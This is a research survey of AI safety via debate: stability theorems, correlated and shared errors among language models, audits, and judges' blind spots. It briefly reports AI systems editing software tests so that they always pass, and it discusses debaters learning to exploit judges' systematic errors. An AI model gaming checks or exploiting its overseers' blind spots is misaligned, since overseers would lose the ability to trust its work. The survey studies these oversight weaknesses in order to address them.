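Suppose Bob says that 101 true pieces of evidence have a 10% chance of all failing together and otherwise all hold. His probability for each piece on its own is off by ten points. But given that the first piece has failed, he is certain that the second has failed too, so his conditional probability for the second is off by a hundred points. With ε at 10%, the new definition includes this distribution, but the old one excluded it. Under the old definition, each piece had to keep roughly a 90% chance of being right however many of the others had failed, which ruled out a common cause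 of failure by assumption.

According to a footnote in the revised paper, the preprint's definition of stability led to an error in its main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, who joined as authors for the revision, found and fixed it. The correction affects what redundancy can achieve. The preprint worked with ρ = ½, so errors in the subclaims shrank as they passed up to the conclusion. With marginal probabilities, ρ cannot be below 1.

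The preprint also included Theorem 8.3, which was meant to show that stable arguments are common. It defined a problem as *s*-supported if every question that a human would have to answer has *s* substitute questions, each of which gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − ε/(4*n*), whatever the answers to the others. Brown-Cohen and colleagues then built an argument out of repeated majority votes, adapting a method John von Neumann published in 1956 for making reliable circuits from unreliable parts. Each level of voting multiplies the evidence needed, so with five copies per vote and five levels, each original judgement would need 3,125 independent pieces of support.

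Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that this assumption is weak. Asking people more questions cannot verify that the evidence is independent; that requires knowing how the evidence arose. If it isn't independent, the majority vote may differ from the correct answer to the original question, and even a flawless debate about the vote would then reach a false conclusion. They concluded that in this case safety itself depends on independence. The July 2026 version no longer includes the theorem, and its definition of stability does not assume independence.

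Political theorists met the same difficulty in Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on majority voting. If voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be right. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this would make modern democracies practically infallible on any choice between two options, an absurd conclusion they blame on the independence premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* reviews later versions with more suitable premises and relates them to shared evidence.

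### One hundred and one votes

Suppose 101 pieces of evidence support a true claim, each misleads in 10% of cases, and the majority decides. If the errors are independent, the chance that 51 or more pieces mislead is about one in 10²⁴. If all the errors have one cause, every piece misleads in the same 10% of cases, and the majority is wrong 10% of the time.

The majority can be wrong even more often than that. When all 101 pieces fail together, fifty of the failures are unnecessary, because 51 are enough to make the majority wrong. If exactly 51 pieces chosen at random fail together in 19.8% of cases, each piece still misleads only 10% of the time, but the majority is wrong almost twice as often as any single piece. Stability allows an error rate of at most ρε, which is 19.8% here because ρ is 1.98. The revised definition guarantees this limit without assuming independence. If the pieces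 were independent, the majority's error rate would fall exponentially with the number of pieces.

Bob can exploit the difference when Alice is right. To give a true claim a 10% chance of being false while treating the 101 pieces as independent, he would have to give each piece about a 44% chance of failing. Alice could then pick any piece and profit from a 44-point error. If he instead says that 51 fail together, he has to give each piece only about a 5% chance of failing. The protocol doesn't require him to treat the pieces as independent, so the growing stakes have to penalize even that small error heavily.

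Real evidence usually falls between complete independence and a single common cause. If every pair of votes has correlation *c* in their errors, the share of wrong votes among *n* varies as much as it would among

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*c*)

independent votes. With *c* = 0.01 and a 10% error rate, two given votes are both wrong in 1.09% of cases instead of 1%. Yet 101 such votes count as only 50.5 independent ones, a thousand count as 91, and no number of them ever counts as more than 100. Two pieces of evidence that a single model produced or checked could easily have a much higher correlation than that.

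### A forum note on correlated evidence

The formula for effective votes appears in *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a 2026 forum note about Theorem 8.3. The note has not been peer reviewed, and its author writes that nobody who works on debate has checked it. The author credits Brown-Cohen and colleagues with identifying the problem, and doesn't claim that the theorem is wrong given its assumptions. Instead, the author considers what happens if a shared blind spot makes those assumptions fail, and models the blind spot as an event that makes every piece of evidence fail at once.

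The note's central observation is correct. A judge who checks pieces one at a time can't tell whether their errors are independent, because each piece has the same error rate either way. If the pieces all fail together, the majority is wrong as often as a single piece, however many pieces Alice adds. The note describes a prover who arranges this deliberately, but two debaters who share a false belief would cause it unintentionally.

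The note adds that one blind spot may affect evidence in several parts of a debate, so that supposedly separate subclaims fail together. Whether this makes matters worse depends on the rule for combining the subclaims. If a claim needs all ten of its subclaims to hold, a single shared cause makes it fail less often than ten separate causes would, just as blind-spot questions spoil fewer reviews when they cluster. If the claim needs only a majority of the ten, a shared cause makes it fail far more often than separate causes would.

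The note also derives a worst case for a judge who knows only the error rate and the correlation. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can exceed its average by a given amount when its variance is known. For a very large number of votes, the majority is wrong with probability at most

*c*ε(1 − ε) / (*c*ε(1 − ε) + (½ − ε)²).

With *c* = 0.01 and ε = 10%, this comes to 0.56%. The votes could reach that figure if just over half of them were wrong in about one case in 179 and about 9.8% were wrong in every other case. These votes count as a hundred independent ones, yet the majority of a hundred truly independent votes would almost never be wrong. The formula for effective votes matches the typical spread of errors but not the risk that most votes are wrong at once.

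The bound holds for very many votes but is too low for 101. Chance adds to the variance when there are fewer votes, so the same inequality gives a ceiling of 1.1% for 101 votes.

The note wrongly claims that total failure is the worst case for any given correlation. When ε = 10% and *c* = 1, all the votes are right or wrong together, so the majority is wrong exactly 10% of the time, but the formula gives 36%. No arrangement of votes can produce that figure, because it would require some cases with a negative error rate. At this ε, the formula is exact only up to a correlation of about 0.44, where it gives 20%. The stability bound for very large majority votes is also 20%, and above that correlation it is tighter than the formula.

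As a partial defence, the note suggests that judges estimate the correlation from past debates and refuse to rely on a vote when the ceiling is too high. Distinguishing 1.09% from 1% at twice the standard error would require checking a pair of votes in each of about 49,000 debates. The author worries about an adversary who behaves well long enough to build a clean record. Innocent errors can go undetected more simply, if the person or model checking the votes makes the same mistake.

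### Doubts that Bob states, and errors that neither debater doubts

Buhl and colleagues treat instability as a problem for usefulness, not safety, and the soundness theorem does hold for unstable arguments. But stability concerns only the probabilities Bob states. It limits how much he can gain by departing from the correct answers, and the completeness proof assumes Alice knows those answers.

When both debaters hold the same false belief, Bob's probabilities don't depart from Alice's answers. This means ε, measured around those answers, is 0, so ρε is 0 whatever the value of ρ. Adding evidence to lower ρ makes no difference if both debaters misjudge the new evidence in the same way. If Alice and Bob added another hundred studies that ignored the patients who quit, the case for the drug would look stronger to them, but there would still be twenty-eight sound studies.

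A shared false belief can also hide how fragile an argument is. Developers who relied on the debaters' answers in the drug review would calculate the ρ for forty sound studies, about 3.6, and might think a limit of 4 was safe. With the correct answers, Bob has to flip only two of the twelve flawed studies to reverse the verdict, so ρ is 12/2 = 6. If the developers set the limit at 4 and training produced an Alice who recognised the flawed studies, the completeness theorem would not guarantee that she could win with this argument.

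Stability can still bound the harm from a shared error if the error rate is known. Suppose that, across many reviews with the same correct answers, both debaters misjudge each final subclaim in at most 1% of the reviews. If the argument is ρ-stable at every level, at most ρ^*d* times 1% of the verdicts are wrong, regardless of how the errors coincide. With ρ = 2 and *d* = 5, that limit is 32%. Someone has to measure the 1% by comparing the debaters' answers with correct ones, because the protocol's rewards do not keep it low.

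## What the judge can correct when neither debater objects

A judge can check the debaters' answers against correct ones even if Bob does not object, although in doubly-efficient debate the judge checks an entry only when Bob disputes it. The official in the drug review would recognise any of the twelve flawed studies on reading it, so a rule that sent the official a few undisputed studies could expose an error that both debaters share. How many studies the official must read depends on whether the aim is to catch the errors in one debate or to estimate how common they are across many debates.

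### Random checks within one debate

Suppose Alice's record has *T* entries, *k* of them are wrong, and the judge checks *m* entries at random. The chance of finding at least one wrong entry is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*T*)^*m*.

In the drug review, twelve of the forty entries are wrong, so a judge who checks five at random has about an 83% chance of finding at least one error, or 85% if the judge never picks the same entry twice. If a record has 1,000 entries and one error, a hundred random checks have only about a 10% chance of finding it. For a 95% chance, the judge would have to check 950 different entries.

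A single error can reverse a verdict, and random checks are then a poor substitute for an opponent who knows where to look. In the million-gate circuit of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the judge needs about 23 bits if the opponent, Bob, names the gate with the error. If Bob cannot name it, the judge needs 950,000 random checks for a 95% chance of finding it.

The judge is more likely to catch a false verdict if it requires many errors. Chen and colleagues use this in their protocol for ε-robust computations. The prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of her list of questions and answers, so that she cannot change an entry after learning which ones the judge will check. She then proves that the computation reaches her verdict with those answers. Finally, the judge picks 2/ε entries at random and compares them with O. If more than a fraction ε of the entries are wrong, the probability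 that the judge picks none of the wrong ones is at most 1/*e*², or about 14%. When ε is 1%, the judge makes 200 checks whether the computation asks a thousand questions or a million.

The drug review is too sensitive to wrong answers for this method. Its verdict stays correct with at most one wrong answer out of forty, so ε is 2.5% and the protocol requires eighty checks, twice the number of studies. Five checks work well only because the debaters' error affects twelve studies, but the protocol must also catch a record with just two false yeses.

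A judge could also play Bob's part in Li and colleagues' protocol, because Bob chooses at random and doesn't need to know which answers are false. In their example, a claim is true if most of the published papers in a field support it, and Alice says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at least a quarter of the papers she counts as support don't support it, so a judge who checks eleven of those she counts, drawn at random, would catch an error about 96% of the time. If she says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim, a single wrong paper could reverse the verdict, and the judge would have to check all 50.

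### Estimating the error rate over many debates

Random checks are much more informative for measuring how often the debaters are wrong. If a fraction *p* of entries are wrong, the chance that 3,000 independent checks find no error is (1 − *p*)^3000, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1%. Developers who check one random entry in each of 3,000 debates and find no errors can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that at most about one entry in a thousand is wrong.

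Larger blind spots take fewer random checks to find. If people would reject 5% of the studies that debates reach, 59 random checks have a 95% chance of including at least one such study. In the earlier example with ρ = 2 and *d* = 5, it took about 310,000 debates for the same error rate to show in Bob's reward.

An audit can also provide the upper limit on errors that the safety case sketch requires, but a limit per entry is weaker than a limit per debate. In records of 1,000 entries, an error rate of 0.1% could affect most records or very few, depending on how the errors cluster. The limit is more useful for shorter records. If each review covers forty studies, an error rate of 0.1% means that at most 4% of reviews contain an error. Reading 75 complete reviews takes the same 3,000 checks and gives the same 4% limit if no errors turn up, and if some do, the auditor can also see whether they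 cluster.

These figures hold only for the kinds of debate the developers sampled. Because training can push Alice towards the blind spot, developers would need to sample the trained system's debates, and sample again when its users start asking about a new field. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use no human feedback after training, so these checks would add to their protocol.

### Letting Bob overwrite some of the answers

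A different remedy does not require the judge to notice any error. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, which Geoffrey Irving posted in May 2025, assumes that people answer wrongly on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution μ, and that nobody knows which ones. Irving lets Bob choose a set of questions whose total probability under μ is at most ε. Whenever the debate consults a person on one of these questions, Bob may replace the answer with any other. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every such change.

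Irving designed the rule for human errors. The post does not discuss errors that both debaters share, but the same reasoning covers them when they concern leaf answers, the answers to the simplest questions, where the splitting stops. Let *S* be the set of leaf questions on which Ô differs from O, and suppose *S* has probability at most ε under μ. If Alice's claim survives every change that Bob may make to Ô, it also survives replacing Ô with O, because the two differ only on *S*. Her claim is therefore true according to O. If the claim is false, some permitted change defeats it. To look for that change, Bob only needs to know which answers the conclusion depends on, not which of his own beliefs are wrong.

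Suppose that in the drug review μ gives equal weight to the forty studies and ε is 30%, so Bob may overwrite up to twelve answers. He believes that all forty studies are sound, but he knows that changing any eleven yeses to noes leaves twenty-nine, one fewer than Alice's claim needs. He changes the first eleven in the pile, and Alice's false claim loses even if none of those eleven studies is flawed.

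But with ε at 30%, Alice would lose even if all forty studies were sound, so her defeat shows only that her argument could not tolerate that much error. If the agency required twenty-five sound studies instead of thirty, her claim would be true, and it would also survive, because subtracting twelve from forty leaves twenty-eight.

Bob's set could be far too large to write down, so Irving borrows a technique called cross-examination. After Bob has seen the question under debate, the system saves a snapshot of him, which the post calls Cliff. For any leaf question, Cliff states whether Bob wants to overwrite the answer, and the system resets Cliff each time so that his choices stay consistent. Operators ask Cliff about a sample of questions from μ to check that he does not overwrite too many answers, which requires no human answers. Cliff may share the debaters' false belief, but this does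 no harm as long as he can tell which answers matter.

In a long computation, it may be hard to tell which answers matter. Any eleven studies are enough in the drug review, but a verdict with many branches might depend on a few answers that neither debater can identify. Irving is also unsure what the rule achieves when the debaters have limited computing power, because they can then consider only sets of questions that have an efficient description. Cliff might have to work out a great deal in advance, and Irving doesn't know how to build up Cliff's choices gradually, since different parts of a debate can involve overlapping questions.

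The rule can correct only errors in the leaf answers. If the procedure includes questions about whether each published study is sound but none about whether a manufacturer withheld unfavourable studies, every leaf answer could be right and the verdict still wrong. Bob may overwrite answers, but he cannot add a question. In a separate forum comment, Irving writes that systematic human bias can make even the full computation unsafe, before debate training is involved. His example is AI systems doing safety research, where people tend to be too optimistic that a new safety scheme will work.

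### How large ε should be, and what it costs

The protection depends heavily on the choice of μ, which could be the natural distribution of questions people receive or the distribution of questions trained debaters bring to the judge. Irving warns that debaters might concentrate on strange questions that make up less than a fraction ε of the natural distribution. People could then be wrong about most of what they see in debates while being right about nearly everything else. Developers can observe which questions trained debaters raise, and could use the random checks above to estimate the error rate on that distribution. They would need to repeat the estimate whenever training changed which questions the debaters raise.

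Wei Dai, commenting on the post, asked how experiments could establish ε when many of the questions people would have to answer have no known correct answer. Irving replied that teams with more expertise and time can sometimes produce better answers for comparison, which gives some information about ε if developers also know μ. He added that developers could raise ε until it starts to prevent useful work and then lower it slightly, though he conceded that this option "isn't amazing". A value chosen this way would show how much protection is possible without preventing useful work, but the debaters' true error rate might still be higher.

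Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, argued that a single error rate is too simple a model of people, who make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. Manipulation also tends to produce errors in a predictable direction. If developers measure ε with rested experts, it might be too low for tired raters.

Dai's other objection concerns true claims that depend on few answers. For example, suppose the human is replaced with an oracle that always knows whether a computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one particular program. Under a uniform distribution over programs, the oracle's answers that bear on this program have almost no weight. Bob can overwrite all of them, so Alice loses unless she can prove her claim without the oracle. Dai asked whether Bob chooses which answers to overwrite after seeing the question, and in the steps in Irving's post, Bob does.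 Irving's reply to Dai covers only how to set ε.

The drug review has the same problem under a natural distribution. If μ gives equal weight to a million published studies and ε is 0.1%, Bob may overwrite a thousand answers, which is enough to reject all forty studies in any review. Measuring ε within each debate, as Chen and colleagues do, would stop him from concentrating his changes on one review. But developers would then have to assume that errors are rare in every debate, and a shared blind spot can easily violate that assumption, as it does in the drug review.

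### Proof checkers, experiments and later outcomes

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define O broadly enough to include search results, sensor readings and the output of other software, so their theorems also apply when these sources, rather than a person, answer a leaf question. Software is often practical to consult in deployment as well as in training. If the system runs a calculation instead of letting the debaters predict its result, the answer no longer depends on a prediction that both could get wrong. A web search offers weaker protection, because the models may have learned their false belief from the same pages.

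A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. Two debaters who both believe a false lemma therefore can't get a proof of it past the checker unless the checker is faulty. Their failure doesn't show that the lemma is false, since true lemmas can also be hard to prove. People must still judge whether the formal statement captures what they wanted to know, because the checker can't check that.

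Many tasks mix parts that software can check with parts that it cannot. Li and colleagues describe an AI agent that carries out a social science research project. The agent should not calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then build its analysis around the most surprising one, but its instructions might never include this requirement. Software could confirm that every statistic is correct without detecting this fault. A new survey might expose it, because a result that arose by chance would probably not appear again. Li and colleagues also note that AI systems often edit software tests to make them always pass, so an outside check is useful only if the debaters cannot alter it.

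Experiments and later outcomes can test claims about the world. A health agency that doubted the forty studies could commission a trial that follows every patient, including those who quit. If the benefit turned out much smaller than the studies reported, both debaters' predictions would be wrong, whatever they believed about missing patients. Such a trial takes years, so developers could run only a few and would have to reserve them for questions where an error would do serious harm. The trial would also test whether the drug works, not whether the forty studies provided sufficient evidence. If the drug worked even though that evidence was insufficient, the trial would not reveal the debaters' mistake.

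*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines a similar gap in how people test AI systems on science problems. It looks for solutions that reach the right answer by a shortcut, such as finding a number by repeatedly halving an interval (bisection) when the problem was meant to test mathematical analysis. In a sample of 300 solutions, AI auditors from the Gemini and Claude families each flagged about 26%, and GPT-5.2 flagged 46%. Checking the steps for errors does not solve the problem of detecting shortcuts, because a correct bisection contains no wrong step. When a program that looked for wrong steps flagged a shortcut, it was right only about 42% of the time.

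### A judge with the same blind spot

Random checks measure how often the judge disagrees with the debaters. If the judge recognises only a fraction *s* of wrong entries, 3,000 checks without a rejection put an upper bound of about 0.1%/*s* on the error rate. If the judge misses half of all errors, the bound is 0.2%, which is still useful. But if the judge, like the debaters, thinks it normal to leave out patients who quit, *s* is zero for studies that do this, and no number of checks would reveal the problem.

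AI judges are especially likely to miss what the debaters miss. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* found that judges overlook shortcuts on problems they could not solve themselves, so the number of shortcuts they report is a lower bound. It recommends giving judges access to tools and the web. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal, Irving and colleagues point out that human auditors may not know what kind of mistake to look for, because AI systems can solve expert-level problems and still fail in unintuitive ways.

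A judge can correct a false belief if someone argues against it. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about scientific developments such as nuclear fusion and 3D printing of organs. In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When a single AI consultant argued for one of the answers, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. The gain from debate is encouraging for human judges, but one debater was always assigned to defend the truth. When both debaters share the judge's false belief and can choose their answers, neither argues for the truth.

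Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold a true or false belief and grouped them in panels of three copies of the same model. Among judges with the false belief, accuracy fell from 10.9% to 3.9% after the debate. Discussion within the panel then raised it to 15.3%, but reduced the accuracy of judges with the true belief from 97.1% to 84.7%. The researchers had also told the judges to revise the belief for good reasons, so these results may partly reflect how the models handled conflicting instructions.

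Adding more judges helps little if they make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured how strongly errors correlate in juries of a single AI model. On LLMBar, a benchmark for AI judges, the correlation was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and about 0.7 for MiniMax models. By the earlier formula for effective votes, seven judges count as 1.04 independent ones at a correlation of 0.95 and about 1.35 at 0.7. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

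Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that debaters may learn to exploit judges' systematic errors and that diverse juries could reduce this risk. Carro and colleagues found some support for the idea. In three-judge panels of a single model, judges in a correct minority gave up their answer 25.8% of the time, while judges in a mistaken minority adopted the correct answer only 17.7% of the time. In mixed panels, correct minority judges gave up their answer 18.7% of the time and mistaken ones adopted the correct answer 25.8% of the time. The mixed panels varied the judges' personas as well as their models, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. A mixed panel also needs at least one member who recognises the error, and a panel of officials might have nobody who objects to leaving out the patients who quit.

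Irving's rewriting rule can still protect against an error that the judge shares, because Bob overwrites answers without anyone having to recognise that they are wrong. The protection holds only if the shared error affects at most a fraction ε of questions, and a judge who shares the error would underestimate that fraction. A trial that followed every patient could reveal the error even if neither the debaters nor the official had doubted the forty studies. But whether thirty sound studies justify approving the drug also depends on how much risk patients should accept, which a trial cannot determine.

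## How often AI models err together, and what debate does to a shared error

Researchers have measured how often language models make the same mistakes, usually by comparing their answers to the same exam questions. They have done much less work on what happens when two models that share a mistake debate it.

### Telling shared errors from chance agreement

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. If each answers 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81%. A measure of shared error has to exclude this agreement.

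One way to measure shared error is to count how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, and for 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models guessing at random would match a third of the time, but the average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the average pair matched 42% of the time, against 13% for random guesses.

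Models matched more often if they came from the same company, shared an architecture, or were more accurate. On Helm, Kim and colleagues' regression predicts that two models from different companies will match 13.5 points more often if each is one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Random guessing is a low baseline, though, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. If 80% of the models that miss a question choose one wrong option and 10% choose each of the other two, two unrelated models that both miss it will choose the same wrong option 66% of the time. Differences in plausibility alone could therefore produce a figure like the 60% on Helm. Alice and Bob hold the same wrong answer whatever the cause, so the cause makes no difference to their debate. But if a wrong option is plausible enough to attract every model, replacing Bob with a model from another company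 will not help.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for accuracy with a measure they call CAPA:

κ = (*c*_obs − *c*_exp) / (1 − *c*_exp).

Here *c*_obs is the probability that two models agree if each draws its answer from the probabilities it gives to the options. The baseline *c*_exp is the same probability for two independent models that are as accurate as these two and spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more often than independent models would. With four options and two models that are each 90% accurate, *c*_exp is 81.3%. If both models give the same wrong answer to 6% of questions, and each is wrong alone on another 4%, they agree on 92%, and κ is 0.57.

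Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On both of their benchmarks, similarity (κ) rose strongly with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not explain much of the trend. But their baseline also assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen.

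*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) uses a baseline that removes this effect. Tieman and Markou ran 38 models on ten benchmarks, five times each. They judged whether two models' matching wrong answers were surprising by checking how often the other 36 models gave the same wrong answer to the same question. The remaining excess agreement averaged about 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, both for the pairs whose writing was most similar in meaning and for the pairs whose writing was least similar. Part of that excess may come from questions that are hard for every model, because the baseline assumes that a model's errors are spread evenly across questions.

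### Whether stronger models share more errors

Exam questions are a rough guide to debates about human judgement. Picking the preferred one of two responses is a closer task, since it resembles what a debater does when it forms Ô. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave this task to GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and five small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). They measured the correlation between the models' errors on two datasets, RewardBench and PKU-SafeRLHF.

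Two models that each have error rate *p*, and whose errors have correlation *c*, are both wrong with probability *p*² + *cp*(1 − *p*). We calculated the last two columns of the table from this formula and the averages that Hossain and colleagues report, so those columns are approximate.

| Dataset and models | Accuracy | Error correlation | Both wrong | Second wrong when the first is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
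| RewardBench, open-weight | 66% | 0.20 | 16% | 47% |
| RewardBench, GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 5% | 60% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, open-weight | 65% | 0.29 | 19% | 54% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, GPT, Claude and Grok | 71% | 0.60 | 21% | 72% |

On RewardBench, two strong models are wrong together much less often than two weak ones, because they make fewer errors overall. But when one model in a pair errs, the other is less likely to be right if both are strong than if both are weak. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the strong models are only slightly more accurate than the weak ones, and they are wrong together at least as often.

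Choosing strong models from different companies hardly helped on RewardBench. The average correlation was 0.42 between providers and 0.40 among three Gemini models. A strong model and a weak one had a correlation of only 0.07, but debate needs opponents of similar strength, so a weak model would be a poor replacement for Bob.

The trend towards more similar errors has exceptions. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the three Gemini models had a correlation of 0.32, barely above that of the open-weight models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA benchmark. All three matched GPT-4.1's wrong answers more often than shuffled answers would have, but for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.7, the difference rested on only twelve questions that both models missed and was not statistically significant.

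Errors in the answer key can also look like shared errors by the models. If 1% of the answers in a key are wrong and two models give the correct answer to those questions, researchers will count 1% of the questions as shared errors. For a model with a measured error rate of 8%, that is an eighth of its supposed mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six problems on which four models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. On two of the problems, the answer was right but in a format the grader did not recognise. On each of the others, the models had made the same assumption. On one, for example, all four models stated an energy per mole where the key gave it per gram.

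*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. Mistakes in the answer key do not account for most of this overlap. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions as possibly mislabelled, and removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Hossain and colleagues tested another explanation, that strong models fail together because only hard questions are left. When they adjusted for how difficult the open-weight models found each item, the correlation stayed at 0.47 on RewardBench and fell from 0.42 to 0.38 on PKU-SafeRLHF.

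### Questions that every model gets wrong

There are some questions that every available model gets wrong, so no choice of debaters would produce a correct answer. In a company preprint, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3% to 8%). The models did not necessarily give the same wrong answer.

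Josef Chen also asked models the same GPQA questions with and without answer options. With the options, there was no question that every model missed. Without them, there were ten such questions out of 79, or 12.7%, and average accuracy fell from 66% to 51%. The options allowed at least one model to recognise or guess the right answer to each question.

Multiple-choice tests may therefore understate the problem of shared errors in debate. Most measurements of shared error come from questions that list the possible answers, but a debater usually has to find the flaw or the alternative answer unaided.

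### Two copies of one model

Copies of one model share more errors than different models do. When Josef Chen drew repeated answers from a single model, the errors had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. If a model is wrong 15% of the time, a correlation of 0.80 means that when one copy errs, another copy also errs about 83% of the time. A different model with the same accuracy and a correlation of 0.42 would also err 51% of the time. In the study of numerical estimates, the correlation within a model was 0.91.

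Reasoning at length before answering can make a model's wrong answers more likely to be identical. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two open-weight Qwen3 models whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch on or off without changing the weights. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were identical more often with reasoning on, by a median of 13 percentage points. For the larger model on GPQA, the rate rose from 61% to 74%.

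Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell from 37% to 14%. Two copies debating each other would therefore share fewer errors overall. But when both copies do err, they more often give the same wrong answer, and copies that choose their own sides would then have nothing to dispute.

These models have 8 and 32 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current systems. Althoubi cites earlier work by Tan and co-authors, which found that errors a model repeats on every attempt stay equally common or become more common as models grow.

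### Discussions that aim at agreement

Many papers on "multi-agent debate" study a cooperative discussion. Several models answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own, and a vote or consensus decides the result. The models get no reward for exposing one another's mistakes, so the theorems about AI safety via debate do not apply.

Estornell and Liu (2024), in *Multi-LLM Debate*, analysed such discussions mathematically. They assume that a model infers a hidden concept behind the question, using the other models' answers as evidence, and that the discussion affects its next answer only through that concept. Under these assumptions, models with similar abilities or similar answers tend to converge on the majority's opinion. If the majority holds a misconception learned from shared training data, the discussion is likely to end in that misconception.

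In an invented example, a model is 70% sure that it is acceptable for a study to leave out patients who quit. It thinks a reviewer would call such a study sound 90% of the time if the practice is acceptable and 20% of the time if it is not. If the model treats reviewers' verdicts as independent evidence, Bayes's rule raises its confidence to 91% after one reviewer calls the study sound and to 98% after two do. But if both reviewers are copies of the model, their verdicts add almost no information, and the model is wrong to treat them as independent.

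Shared errors also weaken majority voting without discussion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered questions about Colombian law wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen answered correctly on 98.4% of them.

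Discussion can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer that only it holds. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different models whether a response written by GPT-4 contained an error. When the models sought consensus, their joint performance was close to the average of their individual performances. A strong model paired with a weaker one often gave up its correct judgement.

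The same experiment can be used to estimate how often both models in a pair make the same error. Chen, Niu and colleagues calculated that if a perfect judge picked the right answer whenever either model gave it, errors would fall by 18% to 77% compared with the better model alone, depending on the pair and the task. Because the question had only two possible answers, both models gave the same wrong answer in the remaining 23% to 82% of the better model's errors.

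To improve on consensus, they tell debaters to add missing evidence, quote the text exactly and list possible faults in their own claims. This version did better than the consensus-seeking one. It could expose a shared error if a debater quoted the decisive line without seeing why it mattered, but we can't tell from the overall scores how often that happened. Their theoretical analysis doesn't cover shared errors either, because it starts with two debaters who believe different answers.

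### Making one debater defend the answer it rejects

A judge who reads the arguments can reach an answer that neither debater believes. Suppose the rules of the drug review require Bob to argue that the evidence is insufficient. Bob believes all forty studies are sound, but he has to attack some of them, so he lists every weakness he can see. One is that some studies leave out the patients who quit. Bob thinks this is unimportant but mentions it because he has nothing better. The official recognises it as a serious flaw, and Alice loses.

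This works because Bob can see that patients are missing and is wrong only about whether that matters. If the flawed studies contained invented data that looked real to both models, Bob would have no flaws to list. Assigning sides is therefore a more promising way to address errors of judgement than flaws that neither model can detect.

In most of their debates, Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, assigned one debater the correct answer and the other a wrong one. In a variant called open debate, one debater chose its answer and the opponent had to defend the alternative. When the models could choose, judges accepted the wrong answer less often after a debate than after hearing a single consultant.

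Even in open debates, where the first debater chose its answer, the two debaters never defended the same one. The debates in which the first debater chose wrongly come closest to a test of shared error, because its opponent, a copy of the same model, would probably have made the same choice but had to argue for the correct answer. The result suggests that such an opponent helps somewhat, but the comparison is with a lone consultant. Carro and colleagues note that in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, debate consistently beat having the judge answer directly only when the debaters could read something the judge could not.

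More recent experiments also ensure that one debater defends the truth. In their study with human judges, Carro and colleagues told both copies of Claude Opus 4.5 to keep their arguments consistent with their assigned sides, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a common position and express it in different words. Such drift is harmless when both debaters believe the truth, but if they shared a false belief, it would remove the only argument for the correct answer.

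In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) went further in supplying the evidence. They staged debates about detective stories and used each story's solution to prepare the reasons for and against each suspect, so the debater accusing the real culprit could not overlook the decisive clues. Techniques such as jargon and fallacious reasoning still moved the verdicts of 369 participants by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right.

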